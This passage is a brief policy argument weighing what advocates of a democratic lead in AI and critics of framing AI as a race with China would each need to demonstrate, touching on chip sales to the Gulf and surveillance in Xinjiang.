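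Those who want democracies to keep a lead in AI would have to show that the lead lasts, that police in an autocracy couldn't carry out the worst repression with models a year or two old, and that democratic governments would use some of their advantage to help people outside their borders. Parrack's figures support the first claim. There is little evidence for the second, and the chip sales to the Gulf count against the third.

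Critics of describing AI as a race with China would have to show that this rhetoric causes governments to weaken safeguards they would otherwise have kept, since politicians who oppose regulation might find another reason to do so. Researchers could compare similar bills that failed in some legislatures and passed in others, and check whether appeals to competition with China changed any votes. The critics would also have to explain what would stop an autocracy from taking the lead if democracies stopped trying to keep it, and better safety rules in democracies would not reduce the surveillance already in place in Xinjiang.
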